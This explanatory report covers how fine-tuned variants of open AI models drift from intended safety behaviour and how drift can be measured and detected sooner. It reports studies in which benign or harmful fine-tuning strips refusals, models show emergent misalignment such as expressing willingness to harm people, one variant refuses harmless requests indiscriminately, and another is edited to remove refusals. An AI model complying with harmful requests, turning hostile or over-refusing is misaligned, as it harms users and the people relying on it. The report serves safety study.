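# How fast fine-tuned variants of an AI model drift from intended behaviour, and how to detect it sooner

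## Fine-tuned variants, behavioural norms and what a drift rate measures

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model. A company builds and releases a general model, and other people then train it a little more on their own examples so that it answers in Vietnamese, writes in a bank's house style or sorts radiology notes. Each round of training changes the numbers inside the model (its weights), and it may also change behaviour that nobody meant to change, such as how often the model refuses a dangerous request. One released model can have thousands of fine-tuned variants. We can therefore ask how fast the whole population, as well as any single model, drifts from the behaviour the original makers intended, and how soon anyone can notice.

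No published study appears to have followed a deployed population of fine-tuned models over time. Evidence about the speed of change comes from laboratory fine-tuning runs, one-time audits of released models, and simulations and mathematics borrowed partly from genetics. These sources give both measured and derived rates, which call for different kinds of trust.

### Base models, variants and lineages

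A base model is a released model that others start from, and a variant is any model that someone makes from a base model by further training. Many base models have already been trained to follow instructions and decline some requests, and the behaviour that later fine-tuning puts at risk usually comes from this earlier training.

Fine-tuned variants are commonly made in two ways. A full fine-tune may alter every weight. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to some of them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B is a tall thin table and A a short wide one, and training changes only A and B. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, with B eight columns wide and A eight rows high, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The file is small and cheap to make,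 which is one reason there are so many variants.

A variant can itself be fine-tuned to produce further variants. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) formally represents these relations as a tree in which each node is a model and an arrow runs from each parent to each of its children. Every model except the root has exactly one parent, and fine-tuning the parent's weights on one task produces the child's weights. Two children of the same parent are siblings. A variant's lineage is the chain of models linking it to its base model, and each round of fine-tuning in that chain is a generation. The formal treatment assumes that no intermediate model is missing from the record, which is not true of real collections of models.

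The largest such collection is on Hugging Face, a platform where anyone can publish a model. Its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. Counts of derivatives are less certain. A Hugging Face report from August 2026, quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, found 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. The figure had passed 170,000 by 1 December, which fits that rate, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the platform's autumn report. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in a statement to Fortune (2026). The platform's count includes quantised copies, which store the same weights at lower precision to save memory, so it must exceed the number of Qwen variants in the strict sense.

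### From a norm to a violation rate

A norm is a stated standard of behaviour specific enough for a person or a program to grade outputs against. For example, "Do not state a drug dose without telling the reader to check it with a pharmacist" is specific enough, but "Be careful with medical questions" is too vague.

The violation rate is the share of a model's graded answers that break the norm. To measure it, an evaluator gives the model a fixed set of prompts and has a grader mark whether each answer keeps or breaks the norm. If 12 of 1,200 graded answers break the rule about doses, the violation rate is 1%.

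The measured rate depends on the test procedure as well as the model. Harder prompts will raise it, and so may a change in how much randomness the model uses when it picks its words. Grader errors also affect the rate, especially when violations are rare. If a grader catches every real breach but wrongly flags one acceptable answer in a hundred, a true rate of 1% will be measured as almost 2%. Comparing a parent model with its fine-tuned variant, or this month's rate with last month's, is meaningful only if the prompts, sampling settings and grader stay the same.

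### Drift per step, per generation and per month

The drift rate is the change in violation rate divided by the number of training steps, generations or months over which it happened, so the unit has to be stated. For example, a variant's violation rate might rise from 1% to 3% in a fine-tuning run of 400 training steps (a step is one update of the weights), and its maintainer might release a new generation every two months. This same change is a drift rate of 0.005 percentage points per step, 2 points per generation or, if later generations drift by the same amount, 1 point per month.

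Two lineages can drift at the same rate per month but at different rates per generation. A second maintainer who releases every week, and whose variants gain only a quarter of a point each time, also moves by roughly 1 point a month, although the drift per generation is eight times slower. Rates per step are hard to compare between training runs, because a step with a high learning rate moves the weights further than a step with a low one. An experimenter studying a training run will want drift per step, and someone studying inheritance will want drift per generation, while a regulator or an operator mostly cares about drift over calendar time. Converting generations to calendar time requires knowing how often people retrain, and automation could shorten that interval. 凤凰网 reports that in September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories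 on Hugging Face, though that figure covers datasets and apps as well as models.

Drift can be neutral or directional. Neutral drift is random change in a trait that nothing selects for or against. The trait increases in some lineages and decreases in others, and the average need not change. In directional drift, training or selection pushes the trait consistently one way. Geneticists usually use "drift" for the random kind, while writers on AI often use it for the directional kind, which causes a lot of confusion.

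### Which quantity of the population is moving

A population of variants has a distribution of violation rates rather than a single rate, and several statistics can summarise it. The mean violation rate is the average over variants. The spread, often measured by the standard deviation, describes how much the variants' rates differ. The share beyond tolerance is the fraction of variants whose rate exceeds a limit the operator has set. These statistics can change independently.

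Suppose there are 1,000 variants of one base model. A normal variant has a violation rate of 1%, a drifted one has a rate of 3%, and the operator tolerates rates up to 2%. These numbers are hypothetical and keep the arithmetic easy. Later sections use the same example.

| State of the 1,000 variants | Mean rate | Standard deviation | Share above 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 1% | 1.00% | 0 | 0% |
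| All at 1.04% | 1.04% | 0 | 0% |
| 980 at 1%, 20 at 3% | 1.04% | 0.28 points | 2% |
| 700 at 1%, 200 at 0%, 100 at 3% | 1.00% | 0.77 points | 10% |

In the third row, twenty variants have tripled their violation rate, but the mean has risen by only 0.04 points, the same as if every variant had worsened by 0.04 points, which nobody would care about. In the last row, 100 variants, a tenth of the population, are out of bounds, but an operator who watches only the mean would see no change because improvement in 200 others cancels the damage.

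All four rows count each variant once, but people use some variants far more than others. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, reports that in the first seven months of 2026, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. If use of the thousand variants were equally concentrated, fifteen of them would account for nearly all of it. One drifted variant among those fifteen could then do far more harm than twenty among the other 985. A mean weighted by use is therefore the better guide to harm to users, while the unweighted share is the better guide to how the population of variants is changing and what somebody may build on next.

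### What a census of 1.86 million models found

The broadest study of inheritance among real models is *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which covers all 1.86 million public models on Hugging Face at the time. The snapshot seems to date from July 2025, the date that *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) gives for a dataset of the same size. The researchers first paged through the platform's lists to gather each model's metadata, a short structured text with its licence, languages, task and, if the uploader had declared it, its parent. They then fetched the model cards, the free-text documentation that about two thirds of the models had.

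They drew family trees from the declared parents. One tree, which began with IBM's language model Granite 3.1, contained 147 models over five generations. Granite had eighteen children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantised copies, and only two, both fine-tunes, had children of their own. Most families are similarly broad and shallow. The full dataset held 191,072 parent-child links by fine-tuning, but only 40,922 three-generation chains and 10,965 four-generation chains, though a few trees ran to nearly 40 generations. Later generations are also used less. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), another study of Hugging Face, models at least two rounds of derivation from the original accounted for 7% of downloads.

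Laufer and his co-authors then measured how alike related models are. They turned each model's metadata into a list of term counts, giving rare terms more weight than common ones. They scored each pair of models by the angle between their lists, from 0 for no shared terms to 1 for identical lists. There were about 120 million pairs of siblings, so they worked from samples. As expected, members of the same family resembled each other far more than random pairs did. Surprisingly, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent.

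Random copying errors would make models resemble their parent more than their siblings. If each child independently changes 15% of its parent's traits, parent and child agree on 85% of them, while two siblings agree on only about 72% (0.85 × 0.85), ignoring coincidental matches, because both have changed. Siblings can be closer to each other than to the parent only if they tend to make the same changes. Laufer and colleagues conclude that "mutation" among models is fast and directed. Part of the pattern may instead come from fine-tuning software that fills in the same tags for everyone who uses it. The comparison also leaves out adapters, quantised copies and merged models, so it does not cover the LoRA variants described above.

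For single traits, the researchers defined the mutation rate of each parent-child link as one minus the overlap between the two models, where the overlap is the number of values they share divided by the number of distinct values across both. If a parent lists English, French and German and its child lists only English, the rate for that link is two thirds. Each model has only one licence, so the mutation rate for licences is the share of links at which the licence changes, which was 14.98% of 320,065 links. This rate measures change per generation and cannot be converted into change per month from a single snapshot.

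The changes tended to follow consistent directions. Laufer's team ordered the twenty most common licences to match the direction of change between each pair as closely as possible, and the best ordering fitted 132 of 140 pairs. If the changes were random, an ordering should fit little more than half. Models moved from restrictive commercial licences, such as those of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, towards permissive ones such as Apache 2.0, sometimes in breach of the parent's licence. Lists of supported languages shrank from many to a few, and very often to English alone. A parent's model card was on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivative models had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated".

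The licence result is the most relevant to norms, since a term like Gemma's requirement to pass the agreement on to every recipient is a written rule, and some downstream publishers evidently drop it. But dropping the term is the publisher's behaviour, not the model's. The census examined metadata and model cards without running the models or grading any outputs. Whether a variant keeps its parent's licence, languages and other tags does not settle whether it behaves like its parent. Only audits of outputs can establish how far released variants depart from their parents in safety. The census does give a reason to doubt the simplest assumption about a population of variants, that changes in different branches are independent and cancel out.

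### Weak and delayed selection signals

Laufer and his colleagues attribute the trends to environmental pressures, meaning the market and developers' habits. Such pressures act through selection signals, a general term for any information that makes some variants more likely than others to be kept, copied or built upon. Examples include download counts, benchmark scores, user complaints and safety test results.

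A signal can be weak in two ways. It may barely affect which variants survive, as when nobody checks a safety score before choosing a model. Or it may strongly affect survival but correlate poorly with the norm. The census may contain an example of the second kind. Models with a DOI, a permanent identifier like those given to scholarly papers, had 29 times the downloads of models without one. Having a DOI may be associated with care and good documentation, or just with prior popularity, but it is not evidence of how often a model breaks a rule about drug doses.

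The delay before a fault is reported has to be judged against the time between generations of fine-tuned models. If complaints about a variant take ten weeks to reach its maintainer, and people fine-tune a new generation from the latest one every four weeks, the fault may have passed through two further generations before the first complaint arrives. Withdrawing the original variant will not fix those later models. The same ten-week delay would matter much less if a new generation appeared only once a year.

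### Time to detection and time to correction

The damage from a single variant depends on how long it stays outside its behavioural norms, and that time has two parts. Time to detection, or detection delay, runs from the change in behaviour to the alarm. Time to correction runs from the alarm until the maintainer ends users' exposure to the fault by retraining the variant, restoring an earlier version or taking it down.

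If a variant answers 5,000 requests a day and its violation rate drifts from 1% to 3%, it produces 100 extra violations daily. If the alarm comes after 6 days and the repair takes another 14, the total is 2,000 extra violations. Halving the detection time would prevent 300 of them, and halving the repair time would prevent 700. Faster monitoring is most valuable where repair is already quick, as it can be for a company that serves its own models and can switch versions in minutes. With published weights, the repair may never be complete, since nobody can recall copies already downloaded. An early alarm still helps there, because fewer people will have copied the variant or built on it.

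How soon an operator can detect drift depends on how many outputs they can grade. In the running example, the operator of the 1,000 variants can grade 10,000 outputs a day, or ten per variant if spread evenly. At that rate, a normal variant will show about one violation every ten days and a drifted one about three. A single day's sample is therefore little help in telling them apart, because a drifted variant will show no violations on 74% of days and a normal one on 90%.

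Pooling the outputs does not help the operator detect drift either. If every variant is normal, the 10,000 outputs should contain about 100 violations, and that total will vary by about ten from day to day by chance. Twenty drifted variants would raise the expected total only to 104, which is within that variation.

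## How fast behaviour changes during one fine-tuning run

A single fine-tuning run can change a model's behaviour within a few dozen steps. In each step, the training software computes a loss on a small batch of examples. The loss is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the example answers. The software then uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If the examples are recipes or maths problems, the loss doesn't measure refusals, so training does nothing to preserve the weights that produce them.

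### What a hundred harmless examples can do

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on benign data can weaken the refusals of a safety-trained model. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion weights, on 100 random examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. The model's "attack success rate", the share of harmful requests in a standard benchmark that it answered unsafely, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. This is a violation rate for the norm "refuse harmful requests".

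Five passes through 100 examples in batches of 20 take 25 steps, so the violation rate rose by an average of 2.8 percentage points per step. A separate run on 5,000 examples took 1,250 steps and ended slightly lower, at 71.2%, an average rise of 0.05 points per step. The short run's average rate of drift was more than fifty times higher, though the model, learning rate and final violation rate were nearly the same in both runs. If the long run followed the same course as the short one, almost all of its increase came in the first 2% of its steps, which the average over the whole run doesn't show.

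The training method also matters. With a LoRA adapter instead of a full fine-tune, the rate was 2.4% after 100 examples, no worse than at the start, but 44.8% after 5,000. The content of the data can matter far more than the amount. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on ten harmful examples left the same Llama model with violation rates of 69% to 75% on three other benchmarks.

### Why a random update should do little harm

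It is not surprising that fine-tuning on harmful examples weakens refusals. It is harder to explain why recipes and maths problems also weaken them, because safety seems to depend on only a few combinations of a model's billions of weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes this puzzle mathematically and offers a solution.

Springer and colleagues treat each aspect of alignment, such as refusing dangerous requests, as a skill. They measure the loss of a skill as the fall in the average log probability the model gives to the right answers. All the model's weights together can be treated as one point in a space with one dimension per weight. They assume that the model starts out as good at the skill as it can be, so the loss is at its minimum there. Moving the weights in some directions leaves the loss unchanged, while moving them in others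 raises it sharply. For a small change in the weights Δθ, the loss is approximately ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ, where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the model's answers respond to small movements in each direction. The directions in which F is large form the sensitive subspace.

A random step would lie almost entirely outside this subspace. If d of the n directions are sensitive, on average only d/n of the step's squared length lies in them. For a model with eight billion weights and, say, 1,000 sensitive directions, that is one part in eight million. The expected loss is half the squared step length times the average steepness over all directions, and nearly all directions are flat. If benign fine-tuning updates resemble random ones, benign fine-tuning should therefore be safe. The next section discusses a control experiment with random updates that is relevant to this comparison.

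### The fourth-power law

Fine-tuning updates are not random, since each follows the gradient of the same task. Springer and colleagues ask what happens when that gradient, g, initially has almost no component in the sensitive subspace. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by

−t g + (t²/2) H g + terms of order t³,

where H is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, that is, the matrix of its second derivatives. The first term is motion in a straight line, and by assumption it avoids the sensitive subspace. The second term arises because the gradient changes as the weights move. It bends the path, and the bend can point into the sensitive subspace even when the original direction did not. The situation resembles a car that drives north while a steady sideways force pushes it east: its eastward speed is zero at first, but its eastward distance grows with the square of time.

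The rest is substitution. Let γ be the size of H g inside the sensitive subspace, with each direction weighted by the square root of its steepness. The weighted displacement is then about γt²/2. Since the loss is half the square of this displacement, it is at least about

½ (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by 2⁴, or 16. If the bound is 0.001 at some early point in a run, it is 0.016 after twice the time and 0.256 after four times. These values correspond to falls of 0.1%, 1.6% and 23% in the model's typical probability for the right answer. Anyone who tested at the first two points would probably have seen nothing wrong.

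If the gradient overlaps with the sensitive subspace from the start, the displacement grows in proportion to t and the loss in proportion to t², so doubling the time only quadruples the loss. But this case is more dangerous early on, because t² is much larger than t⁴ when t is small.

### What the law assumes, and how far it has support

The result requires an optimal starting point, steepness concentrated in a few directions, a first gradient that nearly avoids those directions, and curvature that pushes the path into them with at least strength γ. It also assumes that training moves continuously down the gradient. With plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate, t is roughly the number of steps times the learning rate. Real runs mostly use noisy batches and optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale the update for each weight, so t does not translate neatly into steps. An appendix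 relaxes two of the assumptions. The model need not start exactly at its best, and the sensitive subspace may rotate during training if γ outweighs the effect of the rotation.

The proof has a gap at very short times. It subtracts a remainder of order t³ from a main term of order t⁴, and for small enough t the remainder is larger. The inequality therefore guarantees nothing until t is large enough for the main term to exceed the remainder, while t must also stay small enough for the approximation to hold. In the ideal case, the fourth power can be derived another way. If the initial straight-line movement leaves the probabilities of the relevant answers exactly unchanged, those probabilities start to change at order t². The loss depends on the square of that change, so it generally starts at order t⁴. The exponent is thus plausible for early training, but the constant in front of it is less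 certain.

The fourth-power law is a derived rate that nobody has yet measured, and the paper's experiments do not follow the loss over time. One set of experiments confirms that steepness concentrates in few directions. Another fine-tunes two small models on seven datasets and computes an overlap score, which measures how much of the total weight change lies in steep directions. The score mostly separated the harmless datasets from the damaging ones for full fine-tunes, but not for LoRA. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA may require calculating the curvature term directly, which would have taken too much computation.

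Their evidence also does not show that every run does damage. On their harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 1.11 before LoRA training on 100 maths problems and 1.10 after, while Qwen3-1.7B went from 1.24 to 3.63 on the same problems. They nevertheless write that all fine-tuning raised harmfulness, and call degradation "structurally inevitable" under their conditions. Either the Llama run did not meet those conditions, or it stopped before the effect was large enough to see.

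Guo and colleagues also find that safety depends on few directions, but their measurements complicate the steep-valley picture. Safety training made the terrain about a hundred times flatter in most layers, and fine-tuning on 100 benign examples then made the last layer 11.2 times steeper. Steepness for a science-question skill increased only 1.2 times. If steepness can rise elevenfold in 25 steps, a formula based on the starting terrain will understate how fast the damage grows. However, it is unclear whether the steepening causes the damage or results from it. Guo and colleagues calculate steepness from the gradients of refusal answers, which are small when a model refuses with near certainty, so some of the steepening may only reflect that the model has begun to refuse less.

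Fourth-power growth must eventually stop, because a violation rate cannot exceed 100%. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that fine-tuning on example answers keeps a different quantity, the divergence between a model's language and human language, below a finite limit as long as the training loss never rises. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers has no such limit, because the reward does not depend on the wording of the reasoning before the answer. The theorem gives no guarantee about refusals, and a finite limit can still be very high.

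### Movement towards danger-aligned directions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights during training instead of deriving their path. They fine-tuned a model on unsafe answers and subtracted the original weights to get a "danger" direction. They got a "safety" direction the same way, by training the original model to prefer safe answers. As a check, they moved the original model's weights along each direction, and its safety fell or rose as expected. They then fine-tuned the model on benign data and measured how far its weights had moved along each direction.

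In all six combinations of three models and two datasets, the weights moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all in the safety direction. Behaviour changed less evenly. When Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 examples from Dolly, another public instruction set, its weights moved from 0 to 6 in the danger direction fairly quickly, while its safety score, given by a separate reward model, fell from about 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, but the score fell below 1. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model leaving a "safety basin", a region within which changes to the weights have little effect on safety. The two phases are common but not universal, as Llama-3.1-8B declined more evenly on Alpaca.

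These observations agree with only half of the fourth-power argument. Loss does grow faster than displacement. In runs of different sizes on Alpaca, Qwen3-8B started with a reward model score of about 5 and ended at 3.8 with a displacement of about 8, or at −0.3 with a displacement of about 12. The drop in score was therefore 4.4 times as large for 1.5 times the displacement, where a square law would predict 2.25 times. The comparison is rough because a reward model's score is not a log probability. But Springer and colleagues predict that displacement into the sensitive subspace starts slowly and accelerates, while Wang and colleagues saw movement that started fast and slowed down. The benign gradients may have overlapped with the danger direction from the first step, which would put these runs in the t² case. It is also possible that the danger direction mostly captures something harmless,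 such as a general readiness to answer, and only partly coincides with the sensitive subspace.

The same measurements yield a risk score for each training example. Wang and colleagues calculate the update that one example would cause, scale it to a standard length within each module of the model, and subtract its component in the safety direction from its component in the danger direction. The score is the sum of these differences over all modules. To test it, they ranked the examples in Dolly by score, took five sets of 1,000 from the riskiest to the safest, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on each. The violation rates were 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%. The rates matched the predicted order in 10 of 12 such tests with different models, datasets and danger directions. Without the scaling, examples with short answers tended to receive higher scores, and the violation rates no longer matched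 the ranking.

This test is more informative about the speed of drift than the trajectories are. All five runs used the same number of benign examples and the same settings, but their drift per step differed by a factor of more than twenty. The choice of examples makes so much difference that no general figure for the drift caused by "benign fine-tuning" can be accurate.

### How emergent misalignment develops over a run

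Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment in 2025, after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and it expressed a willingness to harm people in answer to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions chosen after the fact but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues also compared emergent misalignment to grokking, in which a model memorises its training data and only much later begins to generalise.

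Schreiber and Goldstein tested how quickly misalignment appears by training twelve open models on 5,400 insecure code examples for about 40 steps, saving a checkpoint about every five steps. Each checkpoint completed 240 sentence openings three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The researchers subtracted the scores of a twin model trained on secure code to remove the general effect of fine-tuning on code. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the models, the difference stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply. The model had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill by that step. Across all seven runs that became misaligned, the last safe checkpoint fell between steps 8 and 36, after an average of 93% of the task learning.

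Most runs had no such time course, because only two of the twelve models became misaligned with both random seeds. When trained on reckless medical advice, all twelve models became misaligned early, about 39% of the way through the run. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to subject matter, since their test questions about safety and harm overlap much more with medicine than with code.

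They define onset as the first statistically significant difference, so their dates mark when the change became detectable with 720 completions per checkpoint. With more completions, it might be detectable earlier.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misalignment with training loss instead of steps. In most cases misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss fell, with some fluctuation, so each halving of the loss added a roughly similar amount. They also tried several learning-rate schedules, including ones that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate, and none gave a substantially better aligned model at the same loss. This pattern may be compatible with a late onset of misalignment. A model's score on a task can level off while its loss keeps halving, and misalignment that follows the loss would then seem to appear after the model had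 learned the task.

Schreiber and Goldstein retrained GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default learning rate, which gives a crude check on how long fourth-power growth could last. If misalignment at the end of a run still grew as the fourth power of steps times learning rate, the lower rate should have reduced it by a factor of about a million. It fell by a factor of about four, while the model kept 98% of its task performance. This does not refute the law, which concerns early training on data with no initial overlap, but it is a reason not to extend the curve to a whole run.

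### Whether the change is gradual or sudden

A smooth change can look sudden if the test only records passes and failures. Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 100, the scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the mean falls by one point per step. Answers that score below 30 count as violations.

| Step | Mean score | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0% |
| 30 | 60 | 0.1% |
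| 40 | 50 | 2.3% |
| 50 | 40 | 16% |
| 60 | 30 | 50% |
| 70 | 20 | 84% |

The violation rate barely changes for the first 40 steps and then rises by more than 80 percentage points in the next 30, although nothing special happened at step 40.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice and counted an answer as misaligned if a judge scored its alignment below 30 and its coherence above 50. Turner and colleagues had earlier reported a sharp transition, visible in the weights as a sudden turn in the path of a very small adapter. Rao and colleagues saw one such turn, near step 200 of the first training phase, but it did not recur in later phases, and turns in the path did not consistently match changes in behaviour. They also found that an apparently instant recovery under good financial advice came largely from the good answers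 being longer than the bad ones, and it mostly disappeared once they matched the lengths.

The threshold cannot fully explain the sharp changes. Schreiber and Goldstein used average scores, and the curve for the DeepSeek run still bent sharply after step 8. Wang and colleagues' safety score, which is also continuous, fell slowly and then fast. A fourth-power curve has this shape too, without any jump. With one checkpoint every five steps, a steep but smooth rise and a true jump look much the same.

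An average can change smoothly even when individual answers change suddenly. If a hundred prompts each switch from refusal to compliance at a different step, the mean refusal rate falls gradually even though each answer flips in a single step. Guo and colleagues measured the margin between the model's preference for words that begin a refusal and its preference for words that begin a compliant answer. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal signal was still there, but the compliance signal had overtaken it. If the model always outputs its most probable word, even a slow decline in that margin will flip the answer when the margin crosses zero. The researchers measured the margin only before and after training, so how it changed in between is unknown.

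## How differently variants of the same model change, and how well this can be measured

Wang and colleagues changed the rate of drift more than twentyfold just by choosing different benign examples, so variants of one base model should differ widely in safety. Audits show that they do, but the tests also produce some of the measured differences.

### Medical and legal variants

In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 models, including widely deployed medical and legal fine-tunes and variants made from open models under controlled conditions, with the base models for comparison. They tested the models on general and field-specific safety benchmarks. Benign fine-tuning often changed the scores a lot, but not consistently, and models frequently improved on some benchmarks while getting worse on others. They therefore argue that testing a base model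 is not enough to manage the risks of its variants.

UltraMedical, a public medical variant, can appear much more dangerous than its general-purpose counterpart or somewhat safer, depending on the test. On the high-risk medical questions in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe responses 1.6% of the time and its UltraMedical version 61.2%. But in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tests models as controllers of a care robot, the UltraMedical versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 had lower violation rates than the general models. Both results could be right, because medical fine-tuning may affect how a model answers dangerous medical questions differently from how it responds to dangerous robot commands.

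The training recipe matters too. Another medical variant of the same Llama model had an unsafe response rate of only 4.8% on the high-risk questions. The robot study compared 14 pairs of medical and general models. The medical models' violation rates averaged 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference well within chance, and half of the pairs improved. The 4-billion-weight version of Google's MedGemma did worse than its general counterpart, while the 27-billion-weight version did better. In *The Effect of Fine-Tuning on Language Model Toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) had already found that the toxicity of models fine-tuned by community contributors changed in ways that were hard to predict.

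### Sixteen variants made with one recipe

Public variants differ in data, training method and length of training at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of these caused a change in behaviour. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, avoided some of this problem by making their own variants. To demonstrate SafeTune, their software for measuring and repairing safety loss, they trained four instruction-tuned models with LoRA for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on up to five kinds of benign data. They measured how often each variant refused the harmful requests in seven benchmarks, and averaged the seven refusal rates with equal weight. The table gives the fall in that average, in percentage points.

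| Base model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 2.8 | 29.2 | 39.9 | 23.8 | 28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | 5.6 | 64.5 | 44.2 | 15.7 | 35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | 22.9 | 26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | 4.6 | 0.3 | 31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fifteen of the sixteen variants refused less often than their base models, and the Gemma variant trained on maths stayed level. The average measured fall was 23.5 points per generation, with a standard deviation of about 18.

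Neither the base model nor the type of training data is enough on its own to predict how far the refusal rate falls. Training on code lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate on harmful requests by 64.5 points, to 13.6%, but barely lowered Qwen3-4B's. Training on maths did little harm to any of the four models, while training on general instructions from the Dolly set did a lot of harm to all of them. Seth and colleagues conclude that developers should measure drift in each deployed variant instead of inferring it from the subject of the training data.

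*SafeGene* (2026) found a smaller average effect. Averaged over five model families, attack success rose from 32.2% to 39.9% after fine-tuning. That rise of 7.7 points is a third of the SafeTune average. But the two studies used different benchmarks, and *SafeGene*'s base models already failed almost a third of the tests, so the comparison does not show which training did more harm.

### Other languages and customer data

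Fine-tuning can change a model's safety in one language but not in another. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on the same benign data in nine languages. Compliance with harmful requests rose as much as fourfold, depending on the training and test languages, and the changes did not track general capability.

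Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, found a similar imbalance in Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights. They trained LoRA adapters on 1,800 harmless examples, split equally between English, Korean and Chinese, and used a safety classifier to flag unsafe answers to 291 harmful prompts. Averaged over three training runs, the flagged rate in Korean rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, while they detected no change in English. The Korean rate rose by about as much when they left out the Korean examples. A developer who trained this model only on English and Chinese, and tested it only in English, would therefore have missed the rise in unsafe Korean answers.

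Customer-service data can do even more harm. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh trained open chat models of up to eight billion weights on 5,000 real pairs of messages from a booking service. Averaged across models, the share of harmful requests strongly refused fell from 42.6% to single digits. The drop was largest when the training data still contained customers' personal information. At least a tenth of the answers from models trained on that data were harmful and also leaked personal details. The base models strongly refused less than half of harmful requests even before fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to models with stronger safety training.

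### A survey of small public models

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, surveyed small third-party models on Hugging Face. They used keywords to narrow about 2,700 derivatives of four popular base models to about 1,300. A language model then scored each model's documentation, and the researchers chose a varied set by hand from the top scorers. They kept eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four variants of Qwen3-1.7B, deliberately including some unsafe ones. The sample therefore favours well-documented models and cannot be used to estimate what share of public variants have drifted.

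Safety was scored from 0 to 100 on five benchmarks. The eight models in the Llama group averaged 4.9 points below the instruct model. The worst, at 17.5 points below, was Llama-3.2-1B, which is not a variant of the instruct model but the model Meta made it from. Without Llama-3.2-1B, the average loss is 3.1 points. On a separate scale for help with cyberattacks, leaving it out reduces the average loss from 4.8 points to 0.6.

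The four Qwen variants were on average 0.7 points safer than their base model, but they varied widely. A coding model was 13.5 points less safe, while a model trained to call software functions was 18.5 points safer. The function-calling model also lost 29.7 points on a scale that penalises refusals of harmless requests, so much of its apparent safety may come from refusing requests indiscriminately.

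The model cards did not predict the scores well. The safety score fell by only 1.9 points for a Llama variant whose maker had edited it to remove refusals, and by 2.7 points for a Qwen variant trained on harmful data. Either the edit and the training mostly failed, or the safety scale is not very sensitive for models this small.

### When the judge misreads the answers

Almost all of these figures depend on automatic judges, and fine-tuning a model can change how a judge responds as well as how the model behaves. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four models trained on five benign datasets, using 1,840 harmful prompts. One dataset, ARC, has multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. After training on it, Qwen models often answered harmful requests with a single letter.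 Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged many of these replies as unsafe and passed others.

The Qwen3-8B variant that did best on ARC had a harmfulness rate of 35.8%, against 6.8% for its base model. Much of the rise probably comes from incoherent answers, such as a lone "C", which would be useless to somebody who wants to make a weapon. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to another language model, alongside safety. When perplexity is unusually high, the answers may be nonsense.

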